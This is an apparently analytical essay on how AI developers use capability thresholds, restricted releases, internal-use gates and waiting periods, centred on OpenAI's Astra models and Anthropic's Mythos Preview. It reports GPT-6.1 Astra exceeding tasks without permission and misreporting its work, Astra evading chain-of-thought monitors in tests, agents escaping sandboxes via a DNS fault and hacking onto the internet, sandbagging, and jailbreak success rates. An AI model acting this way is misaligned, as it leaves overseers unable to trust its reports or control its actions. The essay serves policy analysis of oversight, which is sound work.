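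OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can research a question online, operate a web browser and run code. OpenAI rated it High in biology and chemistry, but said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. On a test called World-Class Biology, the agent got four of ten questions right, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. A gap of two or three questions justifies concern but is not conclusive. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* records that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, also tested the agent.

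The rating led OpenAI to apply safeguards, including refusals and expert review of suspicious requests. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reported that one employee thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without such measures. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear and biological security non-profit, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as an example for other developers. OpenAI gave its next major model the same rating for the same reason in the model's system card, *GPT-5*.

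I think both decisions were sound on the evidence the companies had. A false alarm would use some computing power and block some legitimate questions from biologists, while a missed threshold could lead to a great many deaths. Anthropic later reported that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost. But outsiders can learn less from a precautionary rating than they might think, since "High" can mean either that a model can help a novice or that the company could not rule this out. Erring on the side of caution is also much harder at Critical, because OpenAI's framework requires a halt in development at that rating.

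### Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It based the warning on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests, which had shown large advances in programming and hacking. It said government agencies and selected safety organisations would also test the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, the company told the White House that it planned to delay the release.

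On 1 September OpenAI published its evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. This score alone could not show whether Astra had crossed the Critical threshold, which concerns flaws that nobody has yet found. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training (contamination).

It therefore built a new set of 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. Astra ran its own code on the target far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used much less text. The recent dates make memorisation less likely. Twenty flaws in a single piece of software are still a narrow sample, but results on them are more informative than a perfect score on a test the model may have seen.

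The decisive evidence was that Astra built working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system from previously unknown flaws during expert-led assessments. These attacks bear directly on the wording of the threshold and show that the ability exists, so evaluators do not have to interpret a string of failures. They are weaker evidence of reliability, because OpenAI's announcement did not include the number of attempts. Astra's results on the new set were also obtained with the access that OpenAI gives vetted security professionals, and the standard version refuses more.

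OpenAI rated Astra Critical that day, 25 days after its first warning. Reaching a decision had taken much longer in biology. Nine months after releasing Opus 4, Anthropic still described its evidence on biological risk as ambiguous. This is partly because testers can run a cyberattack on an isolated machine to see whether it works, but can't safely do the same with a pathogen, so biology tests measure the real ability much less directly.

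### Can outsiders trust the finding?

As models improve, those below a threshold start to pass the tests for that threshold, and the tests can no longer help decide whether the next model is above it. Human experts averaged 22.1% on SecureBio's virology test, which uses questions with images. Anthropic used that average as its cutoff, but Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the company had judged not to need ASL-3, was already above it.

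By February 2026 Anthropic had found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and such trials take so long that stronger models are released before they finish.

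Developers can write harder tests, and OpenAI's new set of recent flaws shows how to keep a test up to date. Harder and newer tests help less in biology, where the doubt is about what any written test can measure. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, raised this doubt after the Opus 4 decision. Anthropic has also acknowledged that it did not know how much hands-on laboratory skill matters compared with knowledge, or how uplift in its trial would translate into real-world uplift.

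A developer that is unsure can instead treat the model as having crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did. This protects the public from that company's model, but Anthropic noted that, because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act.

A model might also recognise a test and hold back, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI treats sandbagging as an area for research and, if it finds any, plans either to use methods that overcome it or to rely on a cautious estimate of what the model could have scored. Because sandbagging hides abilities, it mainly casts doubt on findings that a model is below a threshold. A finding that a model is above one can rest on results the model can't fake, such as a working attack on a hardened browser.

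The same problem affects tests of how a model behaves. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks alongside tempting security systems that they were not supposed to touch. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted those systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but a model that recognised the trap would have produced the same result. OpenAI says the figures apply only to the test conditions, and it also monitors Astra in use.

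The hardest objection to answer seems to be that the developer assesses its own models. It chooses the tests, decides how hard to try, interprets the results and profits from a favourable finding. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complained that the framework contains little about the tests themselves. Another online review, *ChatGPT Agent*, called a claim to have met OpenAI's High security standard "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". Speed is also a concern, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

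OpenAI publishes its results and reasoning for major releases, and it sometimes brings in outside testers. But its framework promises outside testing only where the company thinks a release warrants it and where such testing is available and feasible. Anthropic went further in version 3.0 of its policy, which requires outside experts to review its Risk Reports in some circumstances and publish their conclusions. The experts must have no major conflicts of interest and must see the reports with few or no redactions. In February 2026, though, Anthropic said that its current models did not yet require such review, and it was only running pilots. Some laws may eventually require audits.

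The three decisions described here don't resolve the objection, because in each the company decided against its own commercial interest. The more dangerous mistake is to clear a model that has crossed a threshold. A High or Critical rating comes with new safeguards and a public explanation, which draw attention to the evidence behind it. A finding that a model is below the threshold changes nothing, so few people have a reason to check it. Outside reviewers would do the most good by starting with the models that developers have cleared.

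## Holding back or restricting a release

When a developer finds that a model has crossed a threshold, or can't rule that out, it usually controls who may use the model. Companies are more willing to use thresholds for this than for any other purpose. In METR's comparison, clauses on halting a release were only slightly more common than clauses on halting development. But the release clauses tend to be more definite, and a company can follow them without stopping its research.

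### What the policies promise

A model that reaches OpenAI's High level must have "robust and effective safeguards" before the company releases it. Staff write a Safeguards Report that covers the ways the model could lead to severe harm, the protection against each, how well that protection works, and the risk that remains. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stronger safeguards or narrower release terms. Under the framework, the group should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and its listed options do not include a permanent refusal.

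Before April 2025, OpenAI had a simpler rule and said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). The change may be smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI had been re-running its capability tests on models with their safeguards on. A model with dangerous capabilities that reliably refused harmful requests could therefore still have scored medium. OpenAI now calls that method flawed and assesses each safeguard separately.

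METR collected similar promises from other companies, all of which in practice delay a release or change its form. Google DeepMind releases a model at one of its critical levels "only after the appropriate governance function determines the safety case" to be adequate. If its first safeguards fail, Amazon "will not deploy the model until we have identified and implemented" further ones. Meta's instruction at its High level is "Do not release", but it also tells staff to reduce the risk to moderate, after which they could release the model.

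Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set similar conditions. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", for example by blocking some answers or using a weaker model for dangerous subjects. Under version 3, when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it must instead "publish a discussion" of how the model changes its latest Risk Report. Anthropic still has to say which thresholds the model has crossed, but the requirement is mainly to explain the release.

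One reason to act at release is that outsiders cannot misuse a model until they have access to it. Before release, the developer can also hire people to try to break the safeguards, and can fix the gaps they find while no real attackers are looking for them.

Delaying a release also does less harm than releasing a model and then recalling it. OpenAI held up parts of Astra's release for several weeks in August 2026. The company presumably lost some revenue, but no customer had yet built a product on the model. If OpenAI had released Astra first and recalled it in September, customers would have had to rebuild their products, and any attacker who had used it to write an exploit (working code that takes advantage of a flaw) would have kept the exploit.

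### The choices at release

A developer whose model has crossed a threshold has four main choices.

| Choice | What the developer must show | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| General release with safeguards | Refusals withstand jailbreaks, and monitoring stops misuse before it does serious harm | Users, through mistaken refusals; the developer, which pays for the monitoring |
| Release to selected users | These users will not misuse the model, and nobody else can reach it | Everyone left out; the developer, through lost sales |
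| General release, with dangerous functions only for vetted users | The public version withholds those functions, and the vetting works | Legitimate specialists who lack approval |
| No release | The weights are secure and internal use is safe | The developer and all its would-be customers |

These choices call for different kinds of evidence. Testers can attack a model's refusals thousands of times and report the percentage of attacks that succeed. OpenAI's "trust-based access" depends on a judgement about people, and a security firm with a good record may still employ one dishonest person or lose a password. Limiting access to a small group helps, because a developer can check fifty organisations individually, but not a million customers.

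Reserving the dangerous functions for vetted users is attractive because most customers still get most of the model. But it is hard to do securely if the same model serves both groups, because the public version still has the dangerous ability. A jailbreak that gets past its refusals gives an attacker much of what the vetted users have.

Whichever release terms the developer chooses, it also has to show that the model won't cause harm on its own, which gets expensive when the model uses tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Customers may face higher prices or tighter usage limits as a result.

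### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, under terms that allowed only security work. The *System Card* (2026), which reports the model's test results, was the first Anthropic had published for a model it was not making generally available.

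Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Its assessment under the policy dealt with known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models, and the automation of research. None of these categories covers a person using the model to break into computers, and Anthropic reported on the model's hacking skills in a separate chapter.

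Anthropic found no reason to withhold Mythos Preview under the categories that did apply. It was unsure whether the model could significantly help people with basic training make known weapons, but it applied safeguards that it considered at least as strong as ASL-3 and judged the remaining risk very low. It concluded that the model did not reach the threshold for novel weapons, and that the risk from such weapons would remain low even after a general release.

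The finding on novel weapons depended on how the threshold was read. Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave weapons teams "significant help" simply by making them more productive. It said it would probably revise the wording. A stricter reader could therefore have concluded that the model crossed a threshold, but that threshold concerned biology, which was not Anthropic's reason for withholding the model.

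Anthropic's managers were more cautious than their policy required, which is a good argument for letting managers go beyond the rules. It also shows a gap in the rules, because a company more desperate for revenue could have sold the same model to everyone and still complied.

Limiting who could use the model may not have prevented outsiders from using it. According to a personal blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), members of a Discord group reached the restricted model by guessing its web address from Anthropic's naming habits and using a contractor's access. A blog is weak evidence, but if the account is right, they got in through an ordinary lapse in account security, which no test of the model's refusals would have caught.

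Anthropic also learned less about its safeguards than it would have from a wider release. It normally pays outsiders to find ways around them and studies how attackers use its models. Because Mythos Preview had so few users, Anthropic based this work on its generally available models instead. A restricted release can therefore leave a developer with limited evidence about whether a general release would be safe.

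### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public on 3 September 2026, two days after rating it Critical, but held back its advanced cyber functions. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version helps with defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security flaws, but won't create exploits. A small group of testers got the advanced functions first. OpenAI planned to extend them to more defenders through Daybreak Blue, its access programme for approved security work.

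The main evidence on misuse for the public version was that Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About a fifth as many prompts got through.

An attacker can try more than once, though. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would succeed at least once slightly more than half the time. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that refuses one version of a trick will often refuse the next. Repeated attempts may also draw attention to the account. Even so, stopping 91.5% of attempts would be a poor defence on its own.

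OpenAI also added several backup defences. Separate programs called classifiers look for misuse, and staff investigate suspicious activity afterwards. Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that look risky.

OpenAI also had to guard against Astra itself taking unauthorised actions. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, at "significant compute cost". When the monitor stops a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be asked to review the action. If a customer's software is running the model through OpenAI's developer interface, the task simply stops.

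The safeguards will stop some legitimate tasks. OpenAI warned that these could include long-running jobs and work with no obvious connection to security, and said it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately intended. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from doing legitimate work to repair their own weaknesses. OpenAI's announcement did not estimate how often the safeguards would stop legitimate work, so outsiders could not weigh the disruption to honest users against the reduction in risk.

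OpenAI disclosed a weakness in the monitoring, which relies partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating details. When testers told it to evade the monitors during sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding reasoning in innocent-looking text. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often as with Sol.

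The UK government's AI Security Institute, however, found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The attacks were on software supply chains, meaning they tampered with code that other programs depend on. The simulated attacks harmed nobody, but they cast doubt on how far OpenAI's own results apply outside its tests.

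OpenAI's terms were still a reasonable compromise. Most customers want Astra for programming and office work, which it can do without writing exploits. Anthropic had chosen a narrower release for Mythos Preview while it developed the safeguards that a general release of later models would need. OpenAI believed it already had such safeguards. Under its threshold, it had to claim publicly, before selling Astra, that they were sufficient for a Critical model.

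### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. On 28 September it said it had shelved the plan because the model did not meet its safety and alignment standards (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

OpenAI canceled the debut of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in tests. It sometimes went beyond its assigned task without asking permission, and it did not always tell users accurately what it had done. It also tried to use external tools when this could be unsafe, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Internal tests found more deception than in the previous model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work.

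Jain also said the model had become less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task got hard. That improvement may be connected to the failure. A model that keeps working past obstacles is more useful, but some obstacles are there because the user or the company wants it to stop. Mint reported that OpenAI had to choose between persistence and making sure the model did nothing unsafe or unauthorised.

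In November OpenAI said it had held the model back to allow more time for safety work, which leaves open a later release, although the press described the release as cancelled. The decision was separate from the training incident of 20 September, in which an agent got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI said that agent was a different model.

None of these accounts attributes the decision to a capability level, though the capability threshold may still have contributed indirectly. OpenAI's framework requires a safeguards report on misalignment for any model at High or Critical, and a successor to Astra would very likely qualify. In such a report, the company may argue that the model shows very few signs of deception. GPT-6.1 Astra's results would have made that argument harder to support.

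But the framework covers severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, and a model that falsely tells a programmer it has finished a job does far less harm than that. OpenAI appears to have applied a broader product standard, that customers must be able to trust what an agent tells them. This is sensible for a model meant to work with little supervision. It also protects OpenAI's business, since customers won't give long tasks to an agent that misreports its work.

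Thresholds therefore explain only part of companies' release decisions. OpenAI's Critical threshold shaped the terms of Astra's release, but Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview over a danger its policy did not cover, and OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior. Someone who knew only the two policies and the models' capability ratings would have predicted a general release of Mythos Preview and a release of GPT-6.1 Astra on much the same terms as Astra's.

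Companies could write down some of their unwritten standards. xAI's framework already includes a condition on behaviour. The company will deploy a system only if it is dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. That standard is low, but it is public. OpenAI has been less clear about the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether a later version meets the same standard or a lower one.

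### The case against restricting access

One complaint about selective access is that it favours large and well-connected organisations, because a developer tends to start with partners it already knows. According to the blog post that described the Discord breach, the first users of Astra's full version included the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted-access programme. These organisations can start securing their systems before others, and security firms among them can sell services that their smaller rivals can't match.

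Developers can reply that a restricted release also benefits people who could never have obtained access themselves. If the maintainers of a widely used browser fix a flaw with the model's help, everyone who installs the update is safer. Access also tends to grow. According to the blog post, 150 organisations in more than 15 countries were using Mythos Preview in June, and OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak.

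This reply works well only for shared software. If a small hospital supplier has a flaw in its own old code, a safer browser won't fix it. To help such firms, developers would have to give them access to the restricted model through a service, or check their code for them. OpenAI does some of this for open-source projects, searching for flaws and writing fixes for free.

Security researchers have a more direct complaint about restrictions, because a model that can write an exploit for a criminal can also show a defender which flaw to fix first. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* cites a TechCrunch report that some researchers feel the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage. They say attackers can use models with published weights and remove the safeguards.

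OpenAI is giving defenders more access in stages. Its *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* argues that trusted defenders should have advanced models before attackers use comparable ones on a large scale. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted to their work. A second tier, Daybreak Red, is for authorised offensive work such as penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission.

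On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, another model it rates Critical, to selected Daybreak Red customers. It planned to admit the rest of that tier over the following weeks. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had already used the model to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

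These figures, which come from OpenAI, support both sides. They suggest that a small group with early access can find many flaws before the public gets the model, but they also show how much more an approved specialist can do than an unapproved one. The best remedy is probably faster and more transparent vetting, with published criteria and a way to appeal. Opening the full model to everyone would also help attackers, who need only one unfixed flaw.

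Another objection is that restraint achieves nothing if rivals release similar models anyway. OpenAI's framework has a clause for this case. In September 2026, however, the leading American companies were acting alike. Anthropic and Google had also put their most capable cyber configurations behind separate access tiers, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, so a company that restricted its model then was not leaving the whole market to these rivals.

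Any of the companies could still loosen its terms to gain customers. OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds, where developers would show that they have adequate protections before crossing each one. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reported in December that the aim is to keep cautious companies from losing out commercially. Even without an agreement, a restriction can be useful if it gives defenders a few months to repair the most serious flaws before a rival's model reaches the public. It is much less useful against biological weapons, because society can't repair its weaknesses to a new pathogen that quickly.

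### Published weights

A developer that publishes its model's weights has fewer ways to restrict how the model is used. Vetting users, banning accounts and monitoring use all depend on the developer running the model on its own servers, so none of them works once anyone can download the weights.

A few safeguards remain in the model. Amazon, for example, removes some dangerous material from its training data and trains its models to resist harmful fine-tuning (further training on new examples). But attackers with their own copies can keep trying to defeat these safeguards for years, using methods that did not exist when the developer ran its tests.

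A developer that plans to publish a model's weights therefore needs to show that the model stays below the threshold even after a capable attacker has retrained it. OpenAI says that publishing weights can require a new assessment, and that its testers should try fine-tuning when they expect the weights to become public. A developer should also leave a wider safety margin than it would for a model on its own servers, because it can't correct a mistake after publication. If the retrained model crosses the threshold, the only safe choice is to keep the weights private.

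Google DeepMind's framework gives the company more discretion. It can accept less than the recommended level of security if "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Open release lets researchers study the model directly and small firms run it without anyone's approval, which answers the complaint about favouritism better than any vetting scheme. But a company that likes the publicity of an open release is poorly placed to weigh those benefits against a risk that falls on everyone else.

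Published weights also limit how long other companies' restrictions remain useful. If someone publishes the weights of a model as good at hacking as Astra, attackers will have little reason to try to get around OpenAI's refusals. Until then, the restrictions give defenders time. How much that helps depends on how quickly they find flaws, write patches and persuade people to install them.

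## Setting conditions for training and internal use

A model may already have the dangerous ability while the developer is still training it, or when the developer's own staff first use it. Limits on who may use a released model don't apply at these stages, so the developer also needs conditions for continuing training and for using the model internally.

### Harm before release

Thieves can copy a model's weights as soon as training produces them, before any release, and a version made for testing may have hardly any refusals to remove. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* warned that an insider could hand the weights to a foreign government, or strip out a model's safety filters and use it in a large cyberattack.

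A model can also do harm while only staff have access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods, which misbehaved during limited internal use in ways that earlier tests had missed. Transformer reported that the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted its benchmark results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, although OpenAI had told it to keep them private. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests based on the failures, and later restored limited access.

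The day after publishing that account, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared such incidents to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when California sued OpenAI in November, the state's attorney general alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

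Models also help to build their successors. Anthropic says that Claude writes over 80% of the company's code, and OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code rose a hundredfold in six months. A model used this way could alter figures or steer researchers towards dead ends, and staff would then judge the next model on bad evidence. Even a model that does neither is a risk if it speeds up the work so much that people can't follow it, which could happen without the company releasing anything. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI has warned that people could lose practical control over AI development in this way.

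### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's clearest rule on training and internal use applies at its Critical level, where it requires safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans". The requirement therefore covers models the company never releases.

The framework's requirements at the High level for self-improvement are oddly lenient. The danger at this level comes from internal use, yet the only safeguard required is strong security. If a model gave every researcher the equivalent of a capable mid-career engineer, the developer could use it to work on its successor without meeting any other condition.

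Google DeepMind deals with internal use more directly. At some of its capability levels for AI research, it must review a safety case before large-scale internal use. When a model reaches an "alert threshold", bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the response plan, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). But a rule about large-scale use may not cover an early trial. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, was only in limited use when it got onto the internet.

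Anthropic used to rely heavily on its ASL-3 security standard. In version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, it keeps those protections for models that could help people make known weapons. For models that can automate AI research, it recommends roughly the fourth level on a security scale from RAND, an American research institute. This level should make it unlikely that even well-resourced attackers could cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. Anthropic also recommends controls on insiders, including the chief executive. These recommendations are for the whole industry, and the company says it can't commit to following them on its own.

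Anthropic's newer rules on internal use mainly require it to publish its reasoning. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report explaining why it thinks the benefits of training and deploying its models justify the risks. Reports must cover any internal model whose risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those in earlier reports, which includes, at a minimum, any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. If such a model appears between reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis.

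The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model already in internal use poses these greater risks, so staff could use it for weeks before the public learned of it. The responsible scaling officer must approve "relevant" development and deployment decisions, but the decision to use the model internally is reviewed in the next Risk Report only after it has been made.

A model can meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research by doubling the pace of AI progress. In November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. If METR measured progress as Anthropic's policy does, the company is close to the threshold. Crossing it would require Anthropic to get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. If Anthropic also had a clear lead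 over its rivals, it would have to delay development until it could make a strong argument that the risk was contained. Without such a lead, it aims to follow its industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

### OpenAI's gates

Since the summer of 2026, OpenAI has gone beyond its framework by adding checks at several points before release. On 28 September, it said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. On 18 November, it described safety reviews that a model must pass to move from research to internal use, and from internal use to release.

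During research, the model runs in sandboxes, which are isolated environments with no live internet access. OpenAI relies heavily on this containment because it does not yet know how the model will behave. Once the model passes the first review, employees can connect it to more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, the company's code and its internal infrastructure, according to ITHome, a Chinese technology site. The model is then less contained, so the reviewers need better evidence about its behaviour. They need even better evidence before release, because the company will then no longer choose every user.

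These gates are useful only if a model can fail one. GPT-6.1 Astra failed the last gate, but OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through further RL, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A company loses less by rejecting a model if it can send the model back a stage instead of abandoning it.

Limited internal use can also serve as a test. OpenAI concluded from using its long-running model that no fixed set of tests could predict everything a model would do. If the company had banned internal use until it was certain how the model would behave, customers might have been the first to encounter the failures that internal use exposed.

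OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, with a board committee overseeing them, so outsiders can't tell which decisions the group must review. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* noted that the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. They add no check before pretraining, even though someone could steal the weights during that stage.

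### What a reviewer would look for

OpenAI hopes its documentation will eventually amount to safety cases, which for now it calls an "aspirational north star". Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe a safety case as a structured argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies safety cases to development as well, including training and fine-tuning. The developer states a claim and sets out the evidence for it, and a reviewer tries to find where the evidence falls short.

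Suppose a developer claims that an RL run is safe to continue because it does not reward cheating, the model can't leave its sandbox, and staff would stop the model if it tried. OpenAI's guidelines indicate the kind of evidence that would support this claim. The developer could show that it had cleaned the training tasks and penalised attempts to exploit the tests. It could also have recent checkpoints attack the sandbox, and store records of the model's actions where nobody can edit them.

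The reviewer should first ask which model staff used to attack the sandbox. If it was older and weaker than the model now in training, its failure to escape is little evidence about the newer model. A lack of alerts is also weak evidence unless staff have staged violations and shown that the monitoring catches them. And if the developer hasn't set out in the case which results would stop the run, it can explain away anything it finds. For models that recognise tests, OpenAI's guidelines recommend setting a level of recognition that would block the run.

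The incident of 20 September shows how a case can fail. The agent found a fault in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates web names into addresses, and got limited access to the internet. Until then, OpenAI could have claimed in good faith that its training environment blocked such access. A network diagram would not have been enough to support that claim. A reviewer would have needed to see the results of determined attempts to get out, including by routes that nobody had thought important. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models make such attempts continuously.

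*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, lists four claims about OpenAI's models that Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, will examine: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims depend on one another. If the reasoning behind subversion could escape notice, a clean record of internal use would be weak evidence that models had not attempted it.

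thezvi doubted that OpenAI's wider plan would be enough but thought it would be a great advance if OpenAI carried it out in full. That seems fair, because even an imperfect written case requires a company to state what it is relying on, so others can check whether the evidence supports it.

### A wait before a model helps build its successor

A waiting period is easier to check than a safety review because it ends on a date, while a review depends on somebody's judgement of the evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones.

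AI companies have used models for small parts of AI development for years, such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, without any person understanding the process. Amodei thinks this may soon be possible and that no company should do it. It is hard to say how much automation between these extremes is too much, so he proposed limiting when companies may use a new model for AI development. The law would bar them from using a significantly more capable model to help improve future frontier models for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

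As an experiment, Anthropic has committed to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). During that time, staff can still test the new model, use it for other work, and continue their research with older models.

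How much a fixed wait between generations slows development depends on how long each generation takes to build. Suppose each takes 90 days, and the next can't begin until a 14-day wait is over. The cycle then takes 104 days, about 16% longer than without the wait. If AI later cut the building time to 10 days, the same wait would make the cycle 24 days instead of 10, or 140% longer.

| Time to build a generation | Added by a 14-day wait | Added by a 60-day wait | Added by a 90-day wait |
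|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 16% | 67% | 100% |
| 30 days | 47% | 200% | 300% |
| 10 days | 140% | 600% | 900% |

A fixed wait slows development only slightly when progress is slow, and more as progress speeds up. This is an advantage because Amodei is worried about a sudden acceleration.

The table overstates the delay, because research doesn't stop during the wait. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated the effect with a model of AI progress. In the model, a 14-day wait kept up throughout the acceleration delayed full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait assume that it starts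 in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

Häggström was much harsher about the 14-day wait. He calculated that if six more generations separated today's models from one that nobody could stop, the waits would delay that model by at most 84 days. He thought a company that believed it might be heading for disaster should stop, whatever its rivals did. Lifland also wanted a longer wait, but saw value in practising with a short one.

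Fourteen days is also a short time to find out what a model can do. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic aimed to finish a full assessment in about a month, and OpenAI took 25 days to go from its first warning about Astra to a Critical rating. A 60-day wait would have been long enough for either. The wait would do more good if the company also had to complete a safety review before it ended. Without that requirement, a company could start using a model on the fifteenth day to develop its successor, even if the model had behaved badly in tests.

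Anthropic's wording leaves two gaps. The wait begins when training ends, so on a literal reading it does not cover checkpoints that staff use for research during training. It also restricts only Anthropic, so if the company released the model on the third day, a rival could use it to improve its own models. Amodei's legal version would close the second gap if it applied to everyone who used the model.

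### Checking, exemptions and cost

Model releases are public, but only the company knows which models its researchers use, so outsiders could easily miss a broken promise about internal use. In November OpenAI agreed to let four organisations, including Apollo and METR, examine its training and internal use. According to ITPro, they may receive model checkpoints, training data and access to monitoring systems, and METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run.

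Apollo will have only six people at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave out confidential details, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomed the arrangement but said it fell short of the employee-level access that Altman had pledged in September. Still, an assessor with complete records of internal use could check a 14-day wait far more easily than a safety case.

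Published reports can't replace this access. thezvi doubted that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling company couldn't easily game. Reports on internal use are especially hard for outsiders to challenge, because they can't try the model themselves.

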